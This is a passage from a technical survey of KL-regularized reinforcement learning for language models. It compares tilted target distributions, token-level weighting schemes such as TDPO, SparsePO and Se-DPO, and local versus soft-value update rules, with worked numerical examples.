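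The tilted distribution can concentrate on a few responses in two cases. In the first, β is small and rewards differ. At β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as one with the same probability under the reference model. In the second, all correct responses have the same reward, but the reference model strongly favours some of them. The others then stay rare relative to the favoured ones, whatever the value of β.

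When correct responses have equal rewards, the optimum is exactly as varied among them as the reference model was, so it is a collapse only by comparison with an even spread. With unequal rewards, the optimum can become much narrower than the reference model, as the last column of the table shows, but the odds between pairs of responses don't determine how many responses share the probability. Suppose a group of responses has a reward 0.1 below the best response and a combined reference probability 100 times as large. The group gets 93% of the probability it shares with the best response at β = 0.05, but less than 0.5% at β = 0.01. A moderate tilt can also increase variety. In the table, the effective number rises from 2.5 to 3.3 at β = 0.1 because the reward counteracts the reference model's preference for A.

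*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL itself, because a model that can't match a target with several peaks can achieve a low reverse KL by covering only one. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match the target under either divergence. They also show that replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target to β π_ref/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This target can also be concentrated.

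Both explanations can be right, since one describes the target and the other describes how training misses it. Dymetman separates them using a model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes three-token strings from a three-token vocabulary, and a string is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses the last token without access to the first, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.1, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on a single string, while the filtered model spreads its probability over nine. Other settings of this restricted model came much closer to the filtered model but scored worse on the regularized objective because they were correct less often. Even with an unrestricted model, gradient ascent led to collapse when β was small.

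### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that the optimum is evenly spread over good responses. The developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

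The second term offsets the difference between the reference model's probabilities for y and z, so all good responses become equally likely. In the table, a threshold of 1.0 makes C the anchor and raises D's reward by β log 9.

In a test of MARA, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs wrote both numbers about equally often. This is better evidence that MARA can prevent collapse than that the ordinary objective's optimum is itself collapsed. Since both answers earn the same ordinary reward, the exact optimum keeps the base model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, the collapsed runs had missed the optimum.

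The gains were smaller in a test on chat prompts. The reverse-KL version of MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly. The forward-KL version did better, scoring 1.60 and averaging 4.62 distinct answers. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the baseline.

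MARA's target gives every response above the threshold the same probability, so a solution with a thousand good phrasings is a thousand times as likely as a solution with only one. The reference model no longer limits the probability of these responses. If the reward model mistakenly gives a nonsensical response a high score, the target makes it as likely as the best genuine response, however improbable it was under the reference model.

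### Full support and effective diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its lemma shows that if the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimum, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse to a distribution that is deterministic or has low support (the set of responses with positive probability).

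The lemma is correct, so the penalty rules out a strictly deterministic optimum, but the positive probabilities can be so small that the optimum is deterministic in practice. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. This factor is 0.000045 at β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10^−44 at β = 0.01. In the table, all four responses remain in the support at β = 0.01, but response A, which the reference model produces 60% of the time, would appear on average about once in 80 million samples.

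### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises rewards without training by drawing n responses from the reference model and returning the one with the highest reward. With n = 16 and the responses in the table, it returns A with probability 0.0003, B with 0.185, C with 0.733 and D with 0.081. If ties are broken at random, C remains nine times as likely as D, so best-of-n passes the equal-reward test.

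For continuous rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar give the best-of-n reweighting factor as n F^(n−1) rather than exp(r/β), where F is the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward no higher than that of the response being reweighted. This factor depends only on how the rewards rank. Doubling every reward gap in the table would therefore leave the best-of-16 probabilities unchanged, but it would square the factor by which exp(r/β) favors one response over another. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model.

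Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n and the tilted distribution nevertheless become similar for long responses. The proof assumes that all responses have the same length m, that the reference model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward is a sum of bounded rewards for individual tokens. It also assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability under the reference model and that no two tokens are equally likely. If n is exp(mδ) and the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the reference model is mδ, then the KL divergence from best-of-n to the tilted distribution, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows.

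The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n = mδ, so both methods stay within the same KL budget. As responses get longer, the token frequencies under best-of-n converge to those of the tilted distribution, so the average rewards per token converge too. The tilted distribution has the highest expected reward possible within its budget. Any distribution within that budget that comes close to this reward must also be close to the tilted distribution in KL divergence.

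The result is limited because it concerns the divergence per token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for the two methods to give some responses very different probabilities. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with response length. At δ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 for 100 tokens and about 10^43 for 1,000 tokens. The two distributions can also differ in structure when responses are short. Under these assumptions the tilted distribution still draws its tokens independently, but Yang and colleagues show that best-of-n makes the tokens depend on each other in an example with two tokens and n = 2. In simulations with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, though, the divergence between the methods stayed at or below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

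Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sources, where the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They assume that the model can get from any context to any other, that it doesn't cycle through contexts with a fixed period, and that the first context is drawn from the model's long-run distribution. The reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring contexts. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token again approaches zero. Their proof builds the tilted distribution with the same backward recursion that gives the desirability z. Its next-token probabilities depend on the position in the response, but they approach fixed values far from the end of a long response.

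This is closer to a real language model, but a model that can end its response still doesn't satisfy the assumptions, because it can't get from the end token to any other context. A reward for a correct final answer usually isn't a sum over neighbouring contexts either.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also ask when the two methods match exactly for a single choice, with no long sequence to average over. If rewards are continuous and never tie, the methods match only when rewards have a maximum and a response's shortfall from it is exponentially distributed under the reference model. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n equals the tilted distribution with β = s/(n − 1).

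## Token weights, discounts and the size of the regularized unit

When the penalty is a plain sum of log-ratios with a single coefficient, penalizing tokens gives the same objective as penalizing whole responses. The same holds for longer segments, such as sentences, because a segment's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Every grouping therefore has the same optimum, the tilted distribution.

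This stops being true if the software changes the log-ratios before adding them. Suppose a response has two tokens with log-ratios of 2 and −1.5, which add up to 0.5. Clipping each token's log-ratio to between −1 and 1 makes the sum 0, while clipping the response's log-ratio to the same range leaves it at 0.5. Dividing by the number of tokens also breaks the invariance, as do some ways of estimating the KL divergence from samples. Most other divergences don't add up over tokens. Forward KL does, but only if the prefixes come from the reference model.

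### Coefficients that vary by position

Suppose the penalty for the token at position t has its own coefficient β_t, so that the objective is the average of r(x, y) − Σ_t β_t log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]. We can solve it backwards, as before. The value of a finished response is its reward. At an earlier prefix, the model picks the next-token distribution that maximizes the average of the next value minus β_t times the KL divergence at that position. The solution is

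V_t(s_t) = β_t log E_ref[ exp(V_{t+1}/β_t) ]

π*(y_t | s_t) = π_ref(y_t | s_t) exp( [V_{t+1} − V_t] / β_t )

where E_ref averages over the reference model's next token. When we multiply the token probabilities, the intermediate values no longer cancel unless all the coefficients are equal. What remains is

log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β_T − V_1(x)/β_1 + Σ_{t=2}^{T} V_t(s_t) (1/β_{t−1} − 1/β_t)

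With several temperatures, the reward now affects a response's probability both directly, divided by the last coefficient, and through the value of each earlier prefix. Two responses with equal rewards can pass through prefixes with different values, which changes their relative odds.

The tree from the worked example shows the size of the effect. If b's reward were 3 instead of 1, a2 and b would earn the same. The reference model gives a2 a probability of 0.05 and b a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1:10.

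| Coefficient on first token | Coefficient on second token | a1 | a2 | b | Odds of a2 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.874 | 1:10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.724 | 1:3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.917 | 1:33 |

In the second row, A still has a soft value of 1.07, while B now has a value of 3. The odds of A to B are exp((1.07 − 3)/2), or 0.38 to 1. After A, the model still writes a2 with probability 0.69, so the odds of a2 to b are 0.26 to 1. A has a lower value than B because steering towards a2 after A incurs a KL penalty. A larger coefficient on the first token makes the model respond less strongly to that difference.

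The reference model is still the only candidate for a response-level prior. It fails the equal-reward test in the second and third rows, so those rows have no such prior. A coefficient that varies only between prompts does not make it fail, because the test compares responses to the same prompt.

The chain rule gives another way to read the second row. The KL divergence of the response is the sum of the two tokens' KL divergences, so doubling the weight on the first token gives the ordinary objective plus an extra penalty on changing that token's distribution.

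### Discounting as a special case

A discount factor γ multiplies every reward and penalty at position t by γ^(t−1). The penalty coefficient at position t becomes βγ^(t−1), and a reward r at the end of a T-token response shrinks to γ^(T−1) r. In the tree, if β is 2, γ is 1/2 and the rewards of a2 and b are 6, then the coefficients are 2 and 1, the discounted rewards are 3, and the odds are again 1:3.8.

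At the last token, the reward and the penalty have shrunk by the same factor, so the balance between them is unchanged. At the first token, the penalty is at full strength, but with γ = 0.99 and 500 tokens, the final reward is discounted to 0.7% of its original value. If two responses of different lengths earn the same reward, discounting also shrinks it more for the longer one, because that reward arrives later.

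Brown and colleagues present their algorithm for a general discount factor, but they state the equivalence of the token and response views only for γ = 1, the value they always use for language models.

### Masks

A mask sets the weight of some tokens to zero. Some masks only exclude tokens that the model doesn't generate as part of its response, such as prompt tokens, padding and tool outputs. Zhang advises developers to leave these out and to count the end token consistently.

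Masking a token that the model does choose sets its KL coefficient to zero. The optimal model then picks the best token at that position, no matter how low its probability under the reference model. With a coefficient of 1 on the first token and a mask on the second, the model in the tree always follows A with a2. A and B then have equal values, and the odds of a2 to b become 1:1. If the mask covers the first token instead, the model always writes B, and a2 never appears.

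*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) masks the KL penalty so that it applies only to tokens in responses with above-average reward, and only where the model's next-token entropy is falling. The penalty measures divergence from the previous version of the model, so it restrains each update without tying the final model to a fixed reference. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 32.6% against the baseline's 30.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 44.0% against 41.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model. The method also changes how updates weight each response, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask.

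### What a weighted DPO loss can target

Direct alignment can handle unequal coefficients exactly. The rule for the next token says that β_t times a token's log-ratio equals V_{t+1} − V_t. Adding these terms over the response cancels the intermediate values:

Σ_t β_t log [π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] = r(x, y) − V_1(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses, just as Z(x) does in DPO, and no normalizers remain. A DPO loss that multiplies each log-ratio by its coefficient therefore targets the exact optimum of the weighted objective, although that optimum differs from the tilted distribution. The argument requires each coefficient to be a fixed function of the prefix, so the coefficient can't depend on the next token, later tokens or the other response in the pair.

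Zhang fits log-ratios to rewards by least squares and notes that putting a fixed positive weight on a whole response's squared error preserves the target, provided the model can represent it. Averaging the log-ratios inside the error changes the target.

The published methods below mostly start from other token-level objectives, and this is where their normalizer problems come from.

### TDPO and learned masks

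*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TDPO, which keeps one coefficient, β, but changes the reward term that the KL penalty is weighed against. At each prefix, the objective scores a token by Q, the average reward when the reference model continues after it, and subtracts β times the reverse KL of the next-token distribution. The optimum multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(Q/β) and normalizes at that prefix.

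In the tree, Q is 0.3 for A and 3 for B. With β = 1, the odds of a2 to b become about 1:22, so this target fails the equal-reward test even though its coefficients are equal. Zhang derives the response distribution for token-level updates of this kind, which is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a product of local normalizers along the response. This distribution matches the tilted distribution only if that product is the same for every response to the prompt.

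These normalizers differ between the two responses in a pair, so they don't cancel as Z(x) does. Zeng and colleagues remove them without an approximation by subtracting the reference model's average Q at each prefix. What remains at each prefix is β times the forward KL from the reference model to the trained model. The loss then compares

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β Σ_t KL(π_ref(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t))

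for the preferred and rejected responses. They present the second term as a constraint on divergence, but on preferred responses the loss rewards a larger forward KL. They noticed this and made a second version, TDPO2, which blocks the gradient through that part and scales the KL terms by a factor α, usually 0.5. These changes don't follow from the original objective.

In a dialogue experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had an alignment accuracy of 59.4% and a response entropy of 3.2. The derived loss reached 60.1% and 4.7, and TDPO2, which modifies that loss, reached 67.3% and 4.9. Most of the gain in entropy therefore came with the derived loss, and most of the gain in accuracy came with the later changes. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, TDPO2 gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

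Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) ran a similar film-review experiment in *SparsePO* and found that TDPO2 did not reach higher rewards than the first version. Their method adds a mask m to TDPO's objective, so the coefficient at each prefix becomes βm. The target multiplies reference probabilities by exp(Q/(βm)), so a token with a small m can move further from the reference model for the same Q. The local normalizers cancel again, leaving a masked KL term in the loss.

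The derivation assumes that the mask m depends only on the reference model and the earlier tokens, and that it stays above a small positive number. In practice, one version standardizes the reference model's activations over the whole response, so later tokens affect the weights of earlier tokens. Another learns the mask with a function that can output exactly zero. A third uses separate masks for the log-ratios and the KL term, although the derivation requires a single mask.

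In the film-review task, models trained with the activation-based mask got higher rewards than DPO models at moderate KL divergence, and models trained with the learned masks covered a much wider range of divergence. With separate masks, about 80% of the weights on the log-ratios were zero early in training, and as few as 20% were zero by the end. On reasoning tasks, the gains over other methods were at most 2 percentage points.

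### Se-DPO, TGDPO and attention weights

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives each token its own coefficient β_t and solves for one position at a time. The solution multiplies the token's reference probability by exp(r_t/β_t), where r_t is the reward for that token alone, so it leaves out the value of what comes later. If the whole reward arrives at the end, every earlier token keeps its reference distribution. In the tree with both coefficients set to 1, the odds of a2 to b would be 1:1.4.

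The loss drops the normalizer at each position. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these normalizers generally don't cancel, and they call the loss a "principled approximation". The loss also reverses the token weighting in their formula. The formula expresses each token's reward as β_t times its log-ratio, plus the normalizer, so a token with a small β_t should get a small weight. The loss instead multiplies the ordinary implicit reward by a "credit" of β/β_t, which gives that token a large weight.

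A small network sets the credits during training from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. The software then rescales them to average 1 within each response. The credits therefore depend on the current model, the chosen token and the rest of the response, and a fixed objective with coefficients β_t doesn't describe them. This matters for the results, because the changing credits produced most of the improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges responses against those of a fixed competitor, an 8-billion-parameter model had these win rates:

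| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% |
| Credits frozen after an initial period | 41.2% |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% |

Se-DPO's average response was also about 21% longer than DPO's. Se-DPO still led by 9 points after a correction for length, but its average score on MT-Bench, a test that includes mathematics and coding, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) take prefixes from a fixed dataset so that they can solve for each token separately. Their target multiplies the reference probability by exp(r_t/(βf)), where f is a weight based on an existing token-level reward. The loss multiplies each log-ratio by βf and leaves out the sum of local normalizers. They justify this by noting that the sum doesn't depend on the trained model and that the logistic function σ is increasing, so adding a constant inside σ doesn't change which model maximizes the preference probability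 for a given pair.

The argument holds for a single pair but not for the average loss over many comparisons. Suppose labelers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the omitted normalizers account for all of that gap. The weighted log-ratios should then be equal, but without the normalizers the loss is lowest when they differ by 1. In practice, the weight f is also 1 + α times the token reward in a preferred response and 1 − α times it in a rejected one, so the formula for a response's reward can change depending on whether it was preferred or rejected.

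TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 in one setting with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.7% for DPO. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO dropped to 30.7%, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%. TGDPO takes its token weights from a previously trained DPO model, and changing that model's β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered TGDPO's win rate by only about one point. These results support the method as a training recipe, but win rates don't measure whether equally rewarded responses kept their reference odds.

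Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, apply the weights to the KL penalty for the whole response, which is closer to the exact solution above. They define a weighted log-probability for each response and multiply the corresponding weighted reference probability by exp(r/β), which leaves one normalizer per prompt that cancels. They call the resulting policy only "near-optimal", and their weighted probabilities need not form a proper distribution. If the weights were fixed functions of the prefix, the recursion would give a stronger result, because the exact optimum would satisfy their formula with V_1(x) in place of β log Z(x).

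Their actual weights don't meet that condition. They prompt the reference model to choose the better of two complete responses, then measure the attention from its one-token answer to each response token. A token's weight can therefore depend on later text and on the other response. Words such as "Yes", "No" and "False" received some of the highest weights. The method beat strong baselines by up to 4 percentage points on AlpacaEval.

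### Tokens and text

Even with equal coefficients, a designer may care about the text rather than its tokens. One text can have several token strings. For example, a model might produce "cat" as a single token or as "c" followed by "at", and a reader would see the same word. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its token strings.

The chain rule also applies here. We can treat a token string as a text plus a choice of how to divide it into tokens:

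KL over token strings = KL over texts + average KL over token strings given the text

The last term is never negative, so the KL over texts is at most the KL over token strings. Suppose the reference model writes "cat" as one token with probability 0.09 and as two tokens with probability 0.01, while the trained model uses each form with probability 0.05. If nothing else differs, the KL over texts is zero but the KL over token strings is 0.051 nats, so the regularizer penalizes a change that readers can't see.

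At the optimum of the standard objective, this extra penalty is zero if the reward depends only on the text. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for every token string of a text, so their relative odds don't change, and summing their probabilities gives the text's probability under the tilted distribution. With unequal coefficients, two token strings of the same text can get different factors because their tokens fall at different positions.

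Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use the same decomposition for agents, models that act through software. They add up the probabilities of all outputs that produce the same action, since a JSON object and a function call may carry out the same query. They note that this reduction from strings to actions fails if there are rewards for particular tokens or discounts that depend on output length.

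### The case for unequal weights

People who favour unequal weights point out that a few tokens often decide whether a response is good. A single wrong number can spoil an otherwise correct answer, while many filler words hardly matter. They disagree about how the penalty should reflect this. Zhao and colleagues want to let informative tokens depart more freely from the reference model. Huang and colleagues want stricter penalties on important tokens because those tokens dominate the reward, which makes them the most likely places for a model to exploit the reward's errors. Christopoulou and colleagues also expect that only a handful of important tokens need to stay close to the reference model, leaving the others free to vary.

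The losses differ less than these descriptions do. Se-DPO and the attention-based method both multiply the log-ratios of important tokens by larger weights. In the exact solution, that weight is the penalty coefficient, so a larger weight means a smaller log-ratio for the same gain in value. This fits Huang and colleagues' description. But a larger weight also gives the token a larger gradient, so early in training its probability may move further than that of other tokens. If training stops before convergence, important tokens can therefore end up further from the reference model than other tokens, even though the optimum of the corresponding fixed objective would keep them closer to it.

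A designer may also have good reasons not to want a response-level prior. The reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses can reflect accidents of its training data, and preserving them may matter less than preserving some other feature. For example, the designer may want the mix of languages or formats to stay roughly the same. If the opening tokens determine both, a larger coefficient on those tokens adds a penalty for changing that mix. In the tree, raising the first coefficient from 1 to 2 increases the probability of A from 0.13 to 0.28, closer to the reference model's 0.5, but the odds of a2 to b no longer match the reference model's. If the designer objects only to particular odds, changing the reward for those responses corrects those odds and keeps the equal-reward rule for the rest.

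## Improving each token separately and planning for the whole response

TDPO showed that weighting all tokens equally doesn't guarantee the tilted distribution. An algorithm also has to assign a value to each token before the response is finished, and two natural ways of doing this lead to different distributions over responses.

The first uses the soft value V, which includes future KL costs, and gives the tilted distribution's token rule:

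π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( [V(sa) − V(s)] / β )

The second uses the advantage, which is easier to estimate. Let μ be the current model and Q(s, a) the average reward if μ writes token a after prefix s and then continues as usual. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q over the tokens μ might write at s. Policy mirror descent, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, uses advantages to improve the model at each prefix separately:

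π⁺(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp( A(s, a)/β ) / N(s)

The local normalizer N(s) makes the probabilities at s add up to 1. This local rule maximizes the average advantage at s minus β times the KL divergence from μ at s, without accounting for how the model will change at later prefixes. The improved model then becomes μ for the next update. In the first update, μ is the reference model, so we can compare the two rules directly.

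### The path normalizer

With a single reward at the end, a token's advantage is the change it causes in the average reward that μ can expect. Over a whole response these changes add up to r(x, y) − r̄(x), where r̄(x) is the average reward of μ on the prompt. Multiplying the local rule over all the tokens, Zhang obtains

π⁺(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp( [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] / β ) / [ N(s_1) × N(s_2) × … × N(s_T) ]

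The term r̄(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so this distribution can differ from the tilted one only through the product of local normalizers, which depends on the response's prefixes.

*Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that log N(s) equals the KL divergence from μ to π⁺ at prefix s, because advantages average to zero under μ. The local rule therefore divides a response's probability by a larger number when the update changes the model's next-token probabilities more along that response.

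Here are both rules applied to the A/B tree with β = 1:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Product of local normalizers | Local rule | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.288 | 0.103 | 0.160 |
| a2 | 3 | 0.05 | 2.288 | 0.229 | 0.357 |
| b | 1 | 0.50 | 1.062 | 0.668 | 0.483 |

Under the reference model, A leads to an average reward of 0.3 and B to a reward of 1. The local rule therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.332, while the tilted distribution raises it to 0.517. After A, both give a2 a probability of 0.691. The local rule undervalues A because it averages A's reward using the reference model's probability of 0.9 for the poor ending a1, although the same update lowers that probability to about 0.3.

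The soft value of A is 1.07, which is 0.77 more than its average reward under the reference model. This gap equals log N(A) and makes the odds of A to B too low by a factor of 2.155. The same factor turned odds of 1:10 into 1:22 under TDPO's target, which comes from the same local rule. The odds between a1 and a2 are correct because both responses pass through the same prefixes.

In this example the mistake is fairly small. The local rule scores 0.965 on the regularized objective, compared with 0.65 for the reference model and 1.034 for the optimum. With β = 0.1 the mistake is much worse. The probability of A falls to 0.0009, so the best response, a2, becomes about 55 times rarer than under the reference model, even though average reward rises from 0.65 to about 1.00. The tilted distribution for this β puts almost all its probability on a2.

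### Estimating soft values

Zhang describes a direct repair that uses least squares to fit β times each token's log-ratio to V(sa) − V(s). If the model can match all these targets, only the tilted distribution gives zero error. At the first token of the tree, the target for A is 1.068 − 1.034, or about 0.033, and multiplying 0.5 by exp(0.033) gives the correct probability of 0.517.

The repair needs a soft value at every prefix, whereas regression on whole responses needs only the reward and the soft value of the prompt, since the values in between cancel. Ordinary values are also easier to estimate than soft values, because the reward of one response sampled from μ is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of Q at every prefix along it. One sample isn't enough for a soft value, because the estimate is then just the observed reward. Sampling ten continuations at every prefix of a 1,000-token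 response would take 10,000 continuations, and ten were often too few to find a2 in the tree.

In value-guided decoding, the developer leaves the reference model's weights unchanged and trains a second network to score prefixes. During generation, the software scores the prefix ending in each candidate token, divides that score by β, and adds the result to the token's logit. If the network learned to predict the average reward of the reference model's continuations, decoding follows the local rule and writes A with probability 0.332. If it learned to predict the average of exp(r/β) over those continuations, β times the log of its prediction is the soft value, and with that as the score, decoding writes A with probability 0.517. Zhang proposes this second kind of regression for estimating the soft value of a prompt.

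When rewards are only 0 or 1, an ordinary predictor of success is enough. If the reference model succeeds with probability p from some prefix, the desirability there is

z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

Zhang gives the equivalent formula for prompts, and it holds at every prefix. Using p itself as the score would still give the local rule, and the difference can be large. The table shows how much each rule multiplies the odds of the better of two tokens at β = 0.1:

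| Chance of success after each token | Tilted distribution | Local rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.8 | 55 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The tilted distribution weights two first steps roughly by the ratio of their chances of success, while the local rule depends on the difference. On a hard problem where every first step usually fails, that difference is small, so the local rule barely shifts probability toward a step that is ten times as likely to succeed as another.

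Brown and colleagues' KL-regularized Q-learning algorithm builds each token's value from the policy's log-ratio, so correcting a value also changes the policy. Training moves these values towards future rewards minus future KL penalties. A parameter λ controls how much of that target comes from the rest of the sampled response and how much from the network's predictions for later prefixes. Relying only on the prediction for the next prefix would work badly because the reward arrives at the end of the response.

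These values include the future KL cost that the local rule leaves out, but they describe the current model and become optimal soft values only as the model becomes optimal. In the summarization and dialogue experiments, a language-model judge preferred this algorithm's responses to PPO's at every β tried, though each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the confidence intervals were wide. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that a gradient can also omit future costs if the KL penalty credits each token only with its own log-ratio.

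### Whole-response losses with a local target

A loss computed from complete responses can still have the local rule as its target. Song and colleagues start from the local rule and add up its logarithm over a response, replacing each log N(s) with the KL divergence it equals:

Σ_t ( log [π(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)] + KL(μ(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t)) ) = [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] / β

The left side is the same combination of log-ratios and forward KL that TDPO compares between two responses. Bellman Policy Optimization (BPO) minimizes the average squared difference between the two sides over responses from μ. This loss uses only the final reward and the prompt's average reward, so it needs no value network for intermediate prefixes. Song and colleagues prove that its unique minimizer is π⁺. This holds because each token's error averages to zero under μ given any prefix, so if the total error is zero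 for every response, each token's error must be zero.

Zhang's framework, KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), includes this loss as a special case and also includes a response-level version. That version replaces the sum of KL terms with a single constant for each prompt, and the target becomes the tilted distribution.

Developers have a practical reason to accept the local target. Episodes in agent training can be so long that developers want only one response per prompt. The local version works with one, but one isn't enough to estimate the response-level constant. Averaging over a single response makes the error zero whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing. Developers would need several responses per prompt or a separate predictor. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments on KLPO to future work.

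Song and colleagues tested BPO with a simplified loss. They replaced the current error in the gradient with its starting value, estimated r̄(x) from 16 responses per prompt, and computed each KL divergence over just two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. They also added smoothing and clipping. With a 30-billion-parameter model, BPO averaged 50.5% on three years of the AIME mathematics competition, against 47.4% for the best of four other methods. This is good evidence that the training recipe works, but the simplified loss isn't guaranteed to have π⁺ as its optimum, and we can't tell from accuracy which distribution a model has approached.

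### Token temperature and response sharpening

The same distinction appears in sampling, without any reward or training. Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power α above 1 and normalizes at every prefix. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this gives a different distribution from raising the probability of each whole response to the power α and normalizing, and they call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception.

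Suppose a model writes *a* with probability 0.4 and *b* with probability 0.6. After *a* there is one possible ending, and after *b* there are three equally likely ones. With α = 2:

| | Model | Lower temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response starting with *a* | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.571 |
| Each response starting with *b* | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.143 |

The response starting with *a* is the most likely one, but lowering the temperature makes it rarer. With temperature, the total probability of each first token is squared, which gives 0.4² for *a* and 0.6² for the other token. With the power distribution, the probability of each complete response is squared before adding, which gives 0.4² and 3 × 0.2². *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the temperature distribution as the response's probability raised to the power α, divided by a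 product of normalizers along its path, which is the same structure as in Zhang's formula.

The power distribution is a tilted distribution whose reward is the response's log-probability and whose β is 1/(α − 1). Lowering the temperature credits each token with only its own log-probability, not those of later tokens, so it takes even less account of the rest of the response than the advantage rule does.

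Exact sampling from the power distribution requires sums over all possible continuations, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes. Karan and Du avoid those sums with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Starting from a draft, their sampler picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version using the probabilities of both drafts. It repeats these steps as it builds the response block by block. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the power distribution, though each response takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. Without training, the method nearly matched a model trained with reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on a coding benchmark.

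### The target of one step and the limit of many

A defender of the local rule can reply that training doesn't stop after one update. Once the model has learned to write a2 after A, the next update gives A a higher value. We can test this by dividing one update with β = 1 into K smaller ones, each with a coefficient of K:

| Number of updates | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.413 |
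| 10 | 0.495 |
| Limit | 0.517 |

As the updates become smaller and more numerous, the model approaches the tilted distribution. Using ten times as many updates, each a tenth the size, makes each log N(s) about a hundred times smaller, so their total becomes about ten times smaller. With infinitely small updates, a token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its current advantage. Adding these rates over a response gives its reward minus the model's current average reward, and that average is the same for all responses. After time t, the model is therefore the reference distribution reweighted by exp(t r) and normalized, which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t.

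Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version for discounted problems with finitely many states, assuming exact advantages and a separately adjustable distribution at every state. The length of training then plays the role of 1/β, and a run passes through the tilted distributions for all larger values of β. Explaining why reward often rises with the square root of the KL divergence requires this path. If training continues forever, the policy approaches the reward-maximizing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

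Updates of a fixed size can also reach the maximum reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) notes that larger steps bring each update closer to always choosing the action with the highest value, and that growing step sizes give fast convergence in discounted problems. But a model that reaches the maximum reward can divide probability between equally good responses in any proportion. If we raise b's reward to 3 in the tree and repeat the local update with β = 1, the probability of a1 goes to zero and the odds of a2 to b settle at about 1:40. The reference odds are 1:10, so the limit fails the equal-reward test. With β = 10, the odds settle at about 1:11.5.

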